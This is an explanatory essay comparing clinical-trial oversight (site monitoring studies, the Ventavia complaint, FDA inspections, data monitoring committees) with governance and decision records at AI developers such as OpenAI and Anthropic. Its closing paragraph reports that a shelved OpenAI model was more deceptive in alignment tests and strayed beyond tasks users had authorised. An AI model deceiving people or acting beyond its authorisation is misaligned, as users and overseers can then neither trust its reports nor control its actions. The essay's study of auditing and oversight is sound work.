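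An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, sees a trial's interim results and can advise stopping it. Regulators also inspect a small share of trial sites, often when the sponsor applies for approval.

| Who checks | What they examine | Who appoints and pays them | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site monitors | Patient records and consent forms at each site | The sponsor, often through a contract research company | The sponsor |
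| Central monitors | Patterns in the data from all sites | The sponsor or its contractor | The sponsor |
| Data monitoring committee | Interim results for each treatment group | The sponsor in most company trials, a public funder in some others | The sponsor or the funder |
| Regulators' inspectors | Records at selected sites, and sometimes at the sponsor | The government, partly out of fees from drug companies | The regulator |

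The sponsor therefore pays for most of the checking. Most of the checks are on the sites, which are separate organisations, and the sponsor wants sound data from them because a regulator can refuse to count a bad site's results. But the sponsor's interests are different when an honest finding would stop the drug or delay it by a year. The committee and the inspectors matter most in those cases.

### What visits to trial sites find

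*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports on the ADAMON study, which tested whether more monitoring produces better-run trials. The study randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to two levels of monitoring. At 104 sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the other 109, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, checked other key data only for a sample, and concentrated on whatever could harm patients or compromise that particular trial. The extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site.

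Auditors who didn't know which monitoring regime a site had followed then examined the records of 1,618 patients. They looked for major breaches of the rules on consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of serious harms. They found at least one major breach in the records of 64% of patients at the fully monitored sites and 59% at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers estimated that full monitoring had almost no effect, and their confidence interval excluded a benefit larger than about 8 percentage points.

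The researchers had expected auditors to find major problems in only 5–10% of patients. The actual figure ranged from 18% in one trial to 99% in another, where only one of 68 patients had a clean file. Many of the problems were less alarming than the word "major" suggests. Of the 292 findings about consent, 180 concerned the date next to the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. Brosteanu and colleagues blamed some of the problems on protocols too complicated for busy hospitals to follow.

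Monitors found problems at about the same rate whether they checked a sample of patients or all of them. They recorded problems for 64% of the patients they checked when sampling and 62% when checking everyone. But in some trials the sponsors reacted weakly to the monitors' reports, and patients who joined a site later had no fewer problems than those who joined earlier.

The full regime did better in one respect. Sites mishandled some serious adverse events, such as deaths or emergency admissions, by reporting them late or not at all. They never reported 31% of these mishandled events under the lighter regime and 18% under the full one. This was a side result and the numbers are small (50 events against 23), but a missing event is much harder to find from a distance than a mistyped one.

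The START trial, which tested when people with HIV should begin treatment, included an experiment on whether monitors should visit trial sites. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, assigned 99 sites to annual visits and 97 to none. All the sites had central monitoring and also checked themselves twice a year. Monitors and staff identified serious problems in 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. Most of these problems concerned consent, but visits also uncovered more ineligible participants and more clinical events reported over six months late. Nobody found fraud at any site.

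The visits cost over $2 million and uncovered problems in roughly 55 more participants than expected without them, or about $37,000 per extra participant. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

Visits made a difference in START and extra monitoring made none in ADAMON, but the two trials counted problems differently. START's researchers counted the problems that people found, and people find more when they visit. ADAMON's auditors searched equally hard at every site, so their count is a better measure of how many problems remained. Comparing two AI developers by the number of incidents each has logged could be misleading for the same reason, because the developer with the longer list may just have looked harder.

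Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a systematic review published in December 2021, covers eight studies, including these two. The reviewers were moderately certain that risk-based monitoring, in which monitors concentrate on the sites and data where errors would do the most damage, is no worse than extensive site visits. Across two large studies, the two approaches had nearly identical rates of major problems (a ratio of 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33). The reviewers had low or very low confidence in most of the other evidence.

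It is less clear whether monitors can use central data to choose which sites to visit. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) paired sites that had set off warning signals with similar sites that had not, and sent monitors to both within four weeks. The monitors found at least one major or critical problem at 88% of the sites with warning signals and 81% of the sites without them. When so many sites have a major or critical problem, checking whether a site has one can't distinguish bad sites from ordinary ones.

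### Why checking every record finds few errors that matter

Source data verification was for years the most expensive part of monitoring, and it changes very little. In the 1,168 trials analyzed in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, by Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, it led to corrections to 1.1% of the data that sites had entered, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014). The analysis came from TransCelerate, a group of drug companies that stood to save money by doing less of this work. But *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, by Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), had compared one academic trial's results with and without full verification and found that the treatment effects barely differed.

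Most copying errors are harmless because they are rare and random. A clerk is as likely to mistype the weight of a patient on the new drug as of one on the old drug, so over thousands of patients the errors add some noise but seldom favour either drug. A systematic problem can reverse a trial's conclusion, for example if doctors know who got the new drug and judge those patients more kindly. Comparing the database with the patient records might not reveal this bias, because every entry could match.

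*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of earlier studies, distinguishes discrepancies from errors. A discrepancy is a difference between two records, either of which may be wrong, while an error is a difference between a record and the truth. Monitors who compare a database with a patient's file can find only discrepancies. If a nurse invents a temperature, writes it in the file and copies it accurately into the database, the monitors will find nothing wrong. Likewise, if an AI developer's engineers ran the wrong test, an auditor who checked the published results against the internal test log would find nothing wrong.

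American and European regulators began encouraging risk-based monitoring in 2013, before any of the randomised evidence was available. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) found that 36 of 37 British academic trials units were using central monitoring to guide or supplement visits by 2018.

The current international standard, set by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), follows the same approach. In the ICH, regulators and drug industry associations agree on common rules. The standard's principles and first annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* highlights the standard's emphasis on matching effort to risk and on "quality by design", which means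 preventing errors through a sensible protocol instead of looking for them later.

ADAMON provides qualified support for both ideas. Brosteanu and colleagues were testing a method they had devised themselves, and they left out high-risk trials. They also warn that they haven't shown sponsors can safely stop visiting sites.

### Ventavia: a complaint about three sites

In September 2020, Ventavia Research Group, which ran three Texas sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson, an experienced manager, as a regional director. She worked there for less than three weeks. A US district court's 2024 order in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* gives her account day by day.

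Jackson alleged that Ventavia had injected ineligible volunteers, falsified data, failed to obtain proper consent and followed up poorly on adverse events. She also said that staff had left papers in view that showed who was getting the vaccine and who was getting the placebo, which would undermine the comparison. She reported problems almost daily, photographed some of them and urged managers to stop enrolling volunteers. They paused enrolment on 17 September, although she alleges that they misled Pfizer about the reason. On 25 September she contacted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and vaccines. Ventavia fired her the same day, calling her "not a good fit", and resumed enrolment the next business day.

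The public learned of this over a year later from *Covid-19* (Thacker, 2021), an investigation for the medical journal The BMJ. Jackson had given the journal dozens of documents, photographs, emails and recordings. In one recording, a Ventavia executive said the company couldn't quantify the errors it was finding in its own paperwork. An FDA inspector had phoned Jackson to discuss her report, but the agency did not inspect Ventavia's sites.

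Pfizer, the FDA and Ventavia left the main questions unanswered. Pfizer told The BMJ that it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia in September 2020, made corrections where necessary and found nothing that would invalidate the data. It would not say whether its analysis included the data from Ventavia's sites. The FDA expressed "full confidence" in the data behind the vaccine but would not explain why it hadn't inspected the sites. Ventavia never answered The BMJ, but it told other news organisations that Jackson had not worked on the trial. The BMJ said her documents proved that she had. The Wire noted that Pfizer had meanwhile hired Ventavia for four more trials.

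Even if all of Jackson's allegations are true, the trial's main result probably stands. Ventavia had enrolled just over 1,000 of about 44,000 volunteers when she complained, though a former colleague said the final number was much higher. Pfizer's figure of 95% effectiveness came from 170 cases of Covid-19, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. If Ventavia had hidden ten more cases among vaccinated volunteers, counting them would lower the figure to about 89%. Critics thought The BMJ had lost its sense of proportion, and Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to The BMJ* attacked the article about a week after it came out. But the vaccine's effectiveness doesn't show whether anyone checked these three sites properly, and the public still has only Pfizer's and the FDA's assurances about that.

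Jackson's lawsuit did not settle the matter either. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. District judge Michael Truncale dismissed an early version of the case in March 2023 (*Order and Opinion Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). After she revised it, the government stepped in to end it. Its lawyers argued that the FDA had known about her allegations before it authorised the vaccine, that the case would heavily burden government agencies, and that it conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, in a ruling by Willett (2026).

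The courts also rejected Jackson's claim that Ventavia had illegally retaliated against her. Reiss (2026) explains in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* that the law against retaliation protects people who try to stop fraud against the government, and that Jackson had not shown she was doing so or that her employer knew it. Reporting breaches of a trial protocol was not enough to qualify. So after nearly six years, no court has heard evidence on whether her allegations were true.

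### What nine inspections could have found

After the FDA fully approved the vaccine in August 2021, it published a summary of its inspections. Inspectors had visited 9 of the trial's 153 sites, none of them Ventavia's. Thacker also reported that the inspectors could do only limited checks of the data, because the trial was still running and they did not yet have the figures they needed for comparison.

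Suppose that 3 of the 153 sites were seriously deficient and the FDA had picked its nine at random. It would miss all three only if each of them fell among the 144 sites it didn't visit:

1 − (144 × 143 × 142) / (153 × 152 × 151) ≈ 0.17

The inspectors would therefore have had about a 17% chance of visiting at least one of the bad sites. (According to the 2024 court order, there were over 160 sites, which would make the chance slightly lower.) They would have had to visit 32 sites for a 50% chance and 96 for a 95% chance. Inspectors who visit a bad site may also fail to notice what is wrong with it.

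Small random samples are much better at detecting widespread problems than rare ones. If 30% of the sites had been deficient, nine random visits would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Monitors in ADAMON learned as much from a sample of patients as from all of them because most of those trials had problems in a large share of their patients. An auditor who samples an AI developer's release decisions could learn whether staff routinely skip a step, but would probably miss the one release where a senior manager overruled the safety team.

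Regulators are more likely to find problems if they choose sites deliberately, for instance those that enrolled the most patients or reported suspiciously few side effects. A specific complaint from an insider is an even better guide. Jackson had told the FDA which sites to visit, so the agency can't excuse its failure to inspect them by citing the low chance of picking the right sites at random. Ventavia's managers were apparently worried that inspectors would come, since The BMJ's documents include messages in which senior staff discuss that possibility.

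### What happens to inspectors' findings

Inspectors' findings often don't reach the doctors who rely on a trial. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, searched FDA documents for published trials in which inspectors had found serious violations. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), he identified 57 such trials, 22 of which involved false information. Only three of the 78 papers from the 57 trials mentioned the violations, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them.

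One of the trials tested the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. The FDA found such serious problems at 8 of the 16 sites it inspected that it judged the whole trial unreliable, but the published paper stayed in *The Lancet* without any warning to readers.

Seife wrote in *Slate* that he and his students had documents on about 600 trials in which a researcher had failed an inspection, but the FDA, not the companies, had blacked out so much that they could identify the drug and the company in only about 100. Because he could study only the trials he could identify, his 57 are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how common misconduct is. They do show that even an independent inspector's findings can achieve little when nobody has to tell readers about them.

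### The committee that sees the results first

A data monitoring committee is the only checker that knows how the drug is doing while the trial is still running. Its meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor's staff can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. They leave before the closed session, where the committee members compare the treatment groups. Only a statistician joins them, to explain the figures.

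The committee also keeps two sets of minutes. FDA guidance from 2006 recommends that the sponsor not see the closed minutes until the trial ends, after which the FDA can ask for them. If the sponsor knew the interim results, it might change the trial to suit them. The members also write down their reasons before they know how the trial will turn out, so later readers get an account without much of the hindsight that distorts accident investigations.

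The committees that oversee clinical trials sometimes make very expensive decisions. At the end of November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive called torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million, one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later, the committee overseeing its largest trial reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned torcetrapib. Outsiders can learn from a case like this how a committee acts in practice, which they can't learn from its charter.

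In late 1999, according to NPR's timeline of the Vioxx case, the safety committee for a large trial of the painkiller learned that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 in a similar-sized group taking an older painkiller. The committee let the trial continue and asked the manufacturer, Merck, to plan a separate analysis of heart problems. NPR also reported that the committee's chairman and his wife owned over $70,000 of Merck shares. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of the risk to the heart, and the committee's deliberations became public through lawsuits. The minutes recorded what the members knew and when, but only lawyers with the power to demand documents could use that record.

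On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer, less favourable figures, and it wrote to the company and to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government institute that had convened the committee. Within a day of the announcement, the institute said publicly that the company may have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the results. Two days later, AstraZeneca released an updated figure of 76%, and the final paper reported 74%.

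The correction was small, and some scientists thought the public rebuke would harm confidence in vaccines more than the original announcement. But the committee could make that rebuke only because a government body had appointed it and received its letter. If AstraZeneca had been the only recipient, the members would have had to choose between staying silent and breaking confidentiality.

### What carries over to AI developers

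Clinical trial staff record events as they happen, and electronic systems log who changed an entry and when. An AI developer could keep its decision records the same way. It could also copy the trials' closed minutes by having its release committee lodge minutes with an outside body, which would open them after a fixed period or a serious incident. The company would then not have to reveal its plans straight away, and it could not rewrite its reasons later. Some committee members would probably write less frankly, but members of data monitoring committees work under similar conditions.

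A second source is harder to arrange at an AI developer. In a trial, the site holds the patient's file and the sponsor holds the database, so a company couldn't alter both without another organisation's help. Patients can also say whether they took part. At an AI developer, the same company usually runs the tests, stores the logs and writes the report. Outside testers can keep their own copies of results, and cloud providers have their own records of computing use. For objections, the best second source is often the person who objected, provided the company lets staff keep a copy. People could check Jackson's story mainly because of her photographs and recordings, and she said her managers repeatedly questioned why she had taken the pictures.

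The AstraZeneca case suggests that an oversight committee needs someone outside the company to write to. A committee of a company's own directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can have more formal power than a data monitoring committee, which only gives advice. But it would still need an outside recipient, agreed in advance, to correct a misleading announcement that management refused to withdraw.

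Fixed protocols are hard to apply to AI development. A trial tests one drug at set doses for an outcome chosen years earlier, so an auditor can say exactly what counts as a deviation. An AI developer may still be changing a model in the weeks before release, and may not know which tests it needs until the model shows an unexpected ability. Developers could still write a short protocol for each release before the final results are available, stating the tests, the thresholds and who may waive them. ADAMON is a reason to keep the protocol short, because auditors who check people against complicated rules will record hundreds of breaches that don't matter.

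The biggest difference from AI auditing is that a drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Sponsors pay for monitors and committees largely because the FDA can reject an application or refuse to count a site's data. Neither US nor EU law requires an AI developer to get such approval before releasing a frontier model. A developer can therefore release a model despite a critical audit, unless its insurers, investors or large customers require a good report to do business with it.

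## OpenAI's board and the law-firm review of 2023–24

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors decided that they could no longer rely on what their chief executive told them. They had no outside body to report this to, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee can write to a regulator or a public funder if the company misleads people. The directors fired the chief executive instead, and within five days they had agreed to take him back. A law firm spent three months reviewing the events, and OpenAI published about 400 words on the firm's findings. Much of the detail, including a dispute over whether safety reviewers had cleared particular models, came out under oath only because Elon Musk sued the company.

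### The firing and the return

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that had grown out of it. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered the board in doing its job (Fortune, 2023), but they gave no examples.

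Brockman quit in protest. Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that he and Altman would lead a new research team there. Fortune (2023) reported that 700 OpenAI employees threatened on Monday to leave too. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and on 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had supported the firing but soon said he regretted it. He, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

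A week before OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, anyone assessing the company's governance from its documents would have rated it highly. The board had a duty to a charitable mission instead of to investors, and it had the power to remove the chief executive. But the directors couldn't make the removal last, because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. An outsider can learn a board's legal powers from its charter, but can't learn from it who would leave if the board used them.

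### What the law firm found, and what OpenAI published

OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had formed a committee to oversee a review, interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Both men had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have undone the arrangement that appointed them. That is a good reason to have someone else choose the reviewer, though it doesn't make them dishonest, and Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

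According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. The firm concluded that the directors fired Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

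The board endorsed Sam Altman's return and gave him back his seat. It also added three directors, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees, and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI did not publish the investigation report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). Taylor told reporters that the cause of the ouster was "simply a breakdown in trust".

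WilmerHale confirmed that the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons for removing Altman, so they did believe he had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether he had been. The conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't settle the question either, since a chief executive can mislead a board quite badly without obliging it to fire him.

WilmerHale may well have settled the question in private. It examined the management problems that people had raised with the old board, and it could compare their accounts with emails. But readers of the summary can't tell whether the lawyers searched the company's systems themselves or worked from what OpenAI handed over, so the 30,000-document figure is hard to interpret. Readers also can't tell which interviewees disagreed, or about what.

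### Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the safety board?

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed new models before release. The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. People have conflated three questions: whether the model needed the DSB's review, whether it got one, and what Altman told colleagues about it. Nearly all the public evidence is about what Altman said.

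Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct account under oath. In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked his statement with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in question (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). McCauley gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo.

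In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. One section, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", is not independent evidence for Murati's account. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that every screenshot in the section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever said he didn't know that, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though he had thought he knew at the time.

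Musk's lawyers went further than this evidence, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion on governance seems right, but it is not evidence that the conduct took place.

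Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available to users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. This was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell also gave evidence that didn't favour Musk, saying that his AI company, xAI, probably had a weaker approach to safety than OpenAI, and that in 2023 she had thought Altman's return was the best way to hold OpenAI together.

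Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI's future on the line* (2026). He also denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked if he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

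Other accusations were not made under oath. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied outright, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Two watchdog groups collected many such statements in 2025 as "The OpenAI Files". Nolan (2025) noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the collection had already appeared in the press, so its length shows how often people made these complaints more than how well anyone had checked them.

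It seems fairly likely that Altman told Murati something about the legal advice that Kwon did not agree with. Murati swore to it and had collected screenshots for the memo before the firing, when she could not have known that a court would ask. But a misunderstanding would leave much the same evidence as a lie. The public evidence doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or got one.

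The trial didn't settle it either, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and she adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

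All this seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. Both can be true if the directors were less worried about GPT-4 Turbo itself than about whether they were being told the truth about it. A lawyer could reasonably classify that as a concern about "trust". The distinction hardly matters to someone auditing safety culture, because a board that gets false information about its company's safety checks can't oversee safety, even if the model is harmless. The summary's wording made it easy to misread as a finding that OpenAI had no safety problems.

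### What makes a decision record checkable

An auditor could have answered the GPT-4 Turbo question in an afternoon with a numbered DSB log recording, for every model, the date, the test results members saw, their decision, any objections and the name of the lawyer behind any exemption. OpenAI may have such a log. But the reported testimony depended on people's memories of conversations, and after two weeks of it, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no "smoking-gun document".

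Sutskever's memo had some of the qualities of a good record but badly lacked others. He wrote it before the firing, so hindsight about the week that followed can't have shaped it, and it contained blunt dissent. But he wrote it to support a conclusion he had already reached, having considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He got most or all of the screenshots from one colleague, and he named several people the directors might want to question but spoke to none of the ones he was asked about. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, and when he was deposed, the only copies he could confirm were with his own lawyers.

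A decision record is of little use to an auditor unless someone writes it when the decision is made and gives it a date that a second system can confirm. The auditor will compare that date with the release date. If the approval came two days after the launch, the review was a formality, whatever the minutes contain.

The developer must also be unable to change the record without being detected. One simple method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file. On the day of the decision, the developer sends the hash to an outside body, which learns nothing about the file's contents. An auditor who gets the file two years later can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since that day, but not that it was true when it was written.

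Dissent is harder to arrange, and a long run of unanimous approvals is as ambiguous as an empty log of objections. The record should therefore show who objected and why the decision-maker went ahead anyway. Ideally, it should also include the objector's confirmation that the entry is fair, which an auditor can check by phoning the objector.

Even good records mislead if the company picks which ones the auditor sees. This is less of a problem for model releases than for most of what an auditor would want to know about culture, because many releases are public. The auditor can use news reports and product pages to list every model a developer launched in a year, then ask for the approval behind each one. There are few enough to check them all, so a missing approval would be obvious. Financial auditors use the same method when they trace a warehouse's delivery notes into the accounts.

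According to Campbell, a partner released the model in one country, India, ahead of the review. A list built from OpenAI's own launches could have missed that release, and it would also miss a model that only employees use. To find such cases, an auditor would need a different starting point, such as the partner's records or logs of which models are answering requests on the company's computers.

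### A voluntary review compared with a lawsuit

WilmerHale and Musk's lawyers were looking into some of the same events, with very different powers.

| | The WilmerHale review | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope | Two directors who joined in the deal that reinstated Altman | Musk's claims and the court's rulings on what was relevant |
| Evidence | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, none of them public | Documents the parties had to hand over, and sworn answers under cross-examination |
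| Who controlled what the public saw | The board's special committee | The court, within limits set by protective orders and lawyers' objections |
| How soon | Under four months after the firing | About two and a half years after it |
| What followed | The board endorsed Altman's return and added a hotline and new policies | The judge dismissed Musk's claims |

The lawsuit's great advantage was that lawyers for both sides could question witnesses. OpenAI's lawyer got Sutskever to admit that he had relied on secondhand knowledge, which hurt Musk's case but was very useful to everyone else. A company's own reviewer might ask the same question, but the public would not hear the answer. A court can also order former employees to testify when their exit agreements would otherwise keep them quiet.

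Witnesses still had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever testified that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, that the stake had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He would lose money if his testimony hurt the company, which makes his criticism of Altman a little more believable.

A lawsuit is still a poor way to run an audit. Each side looks for evidence that helps it win, and OpenAI's lawyer complained that Musk's team had highlighted passages in the exhibits before showing them to the witness. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer when Musk's side asked what his stake was worth. The Brockman memo was not part of the case at that stage, and the lawyers argued about whether anyone had ever asked for it. The public saw deposition excerpts and a few weeks of testimony, chosen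 for a dispute about charity law.

The case also existed only because Musk, a billionaire co-founder who had become a rival, wanted to bring it. He was seeking about $150 billion, DW reported, and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs. Most AI developers have no such opponent, so outsiders can't count on a lawsuit like this to learn about them.

Lawsuits can also make future records worse. An executive who has watched colleagues answer for old messages in front of a jury may decide to phone instead of writing next time. This is the best argument for letting a confidential reviewer see things that the public doesn't. But such a reviewer can publish a good deal without quoting anyone. WilmerHale could have reported whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the DSB's approval, whether it got it, and on what date, without revealing trade secrets or identifying any frightened employee.

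### What outsiders can see of OpenAI's board now

OpenAI has rebuilt its board's role in safety since then, mainly through the Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, when it became a body of outside directors led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The reorganized committee had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

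The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it proceed in return for undertakings. California's took the form of a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the main terms in a public statement:

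- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
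- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Outsiders can check some of these terms in minutes, for example by using the public lists of directors to count how many people sit on both boards. The target of two also shows how little separation there was to begin with. If nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, the power to overrule the company is held mostly by the company's own directors.

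Other terms are nearly impossible to check. Outsiders can't tell whether a director who voted for a launch was thinking about the mission or the share price. A written record of reasons would help, but directors know which reasons they are supposed to give and might record those instead of their real ones.

The committee plainly has the power to halt a release, and embedded evaluators can take some disagreements to it, but the value of that power depends on what the members learn and when. The old board could fire the chief executive, yet McCauley testified that its members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Kolter's right to the information that the company's directors receive partly addresses this problem, because management can't leave him out of a briefing that the directors get, but it doesn't help if management misleads all of them.

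If the committee never halts anything, that could mean managers bring it only models that are ready, or that it approves whatever they bring. The minutes could help show which, by recording whether members asked for a test that management hadn't planned and whether the launch date moved as a result. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, delayed or attached conditions to, without revealing anything about the models. An attorney general who suspected a problem could ask for much more, since both attorneys general can investigate charities. Their offices are the closest equivalent OpenAI's directors now have to the public body that received the AstraZeneca committee's letter, though notice of governance changes is very different from notice of a disputed launch.

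### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to protect its board from commercial pressure in a different way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the directors. The company described the arrangement in its filing to go public in October 2026. Fortune's report on that filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. The founders lose that control once fewer than three of them have been left in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

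A securities filing is better evidence than a web page because investors can sue over false statements in it. It is good evidence that the trust exists and has the powers described, but it can't show whether the trustees would use those powers against the founders, or how they would find out that they needed to. Trustees who meet a few times a year and hear about safety mainly from the chief executive would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023.

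The events at OpenAI also suggest a harder test of the trust's power, in which the directors it elected fire Anthropic's chief executive over safety and most of the staff threaten to leave for a competitor. The trust would have a clear legal right to its board majority but perhaps very little company left to govern. Ordinary shareholders couldn't reverse the firing, which is some protection, but in 2023 employees and a large business partner got OpenAI's decision reversed without a vote. Nobody can tell from the filing how the trust would fare. An outsider could learn something from smaller conflicts, such as the trust choosing a director over the founders' objections, if Anthropic ever disclosed one.

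### Decisions that cost the company money

Because outsiders can see so little of this, they look for decisions that a careless company would not have made. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, a Reuters article from September 2026, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

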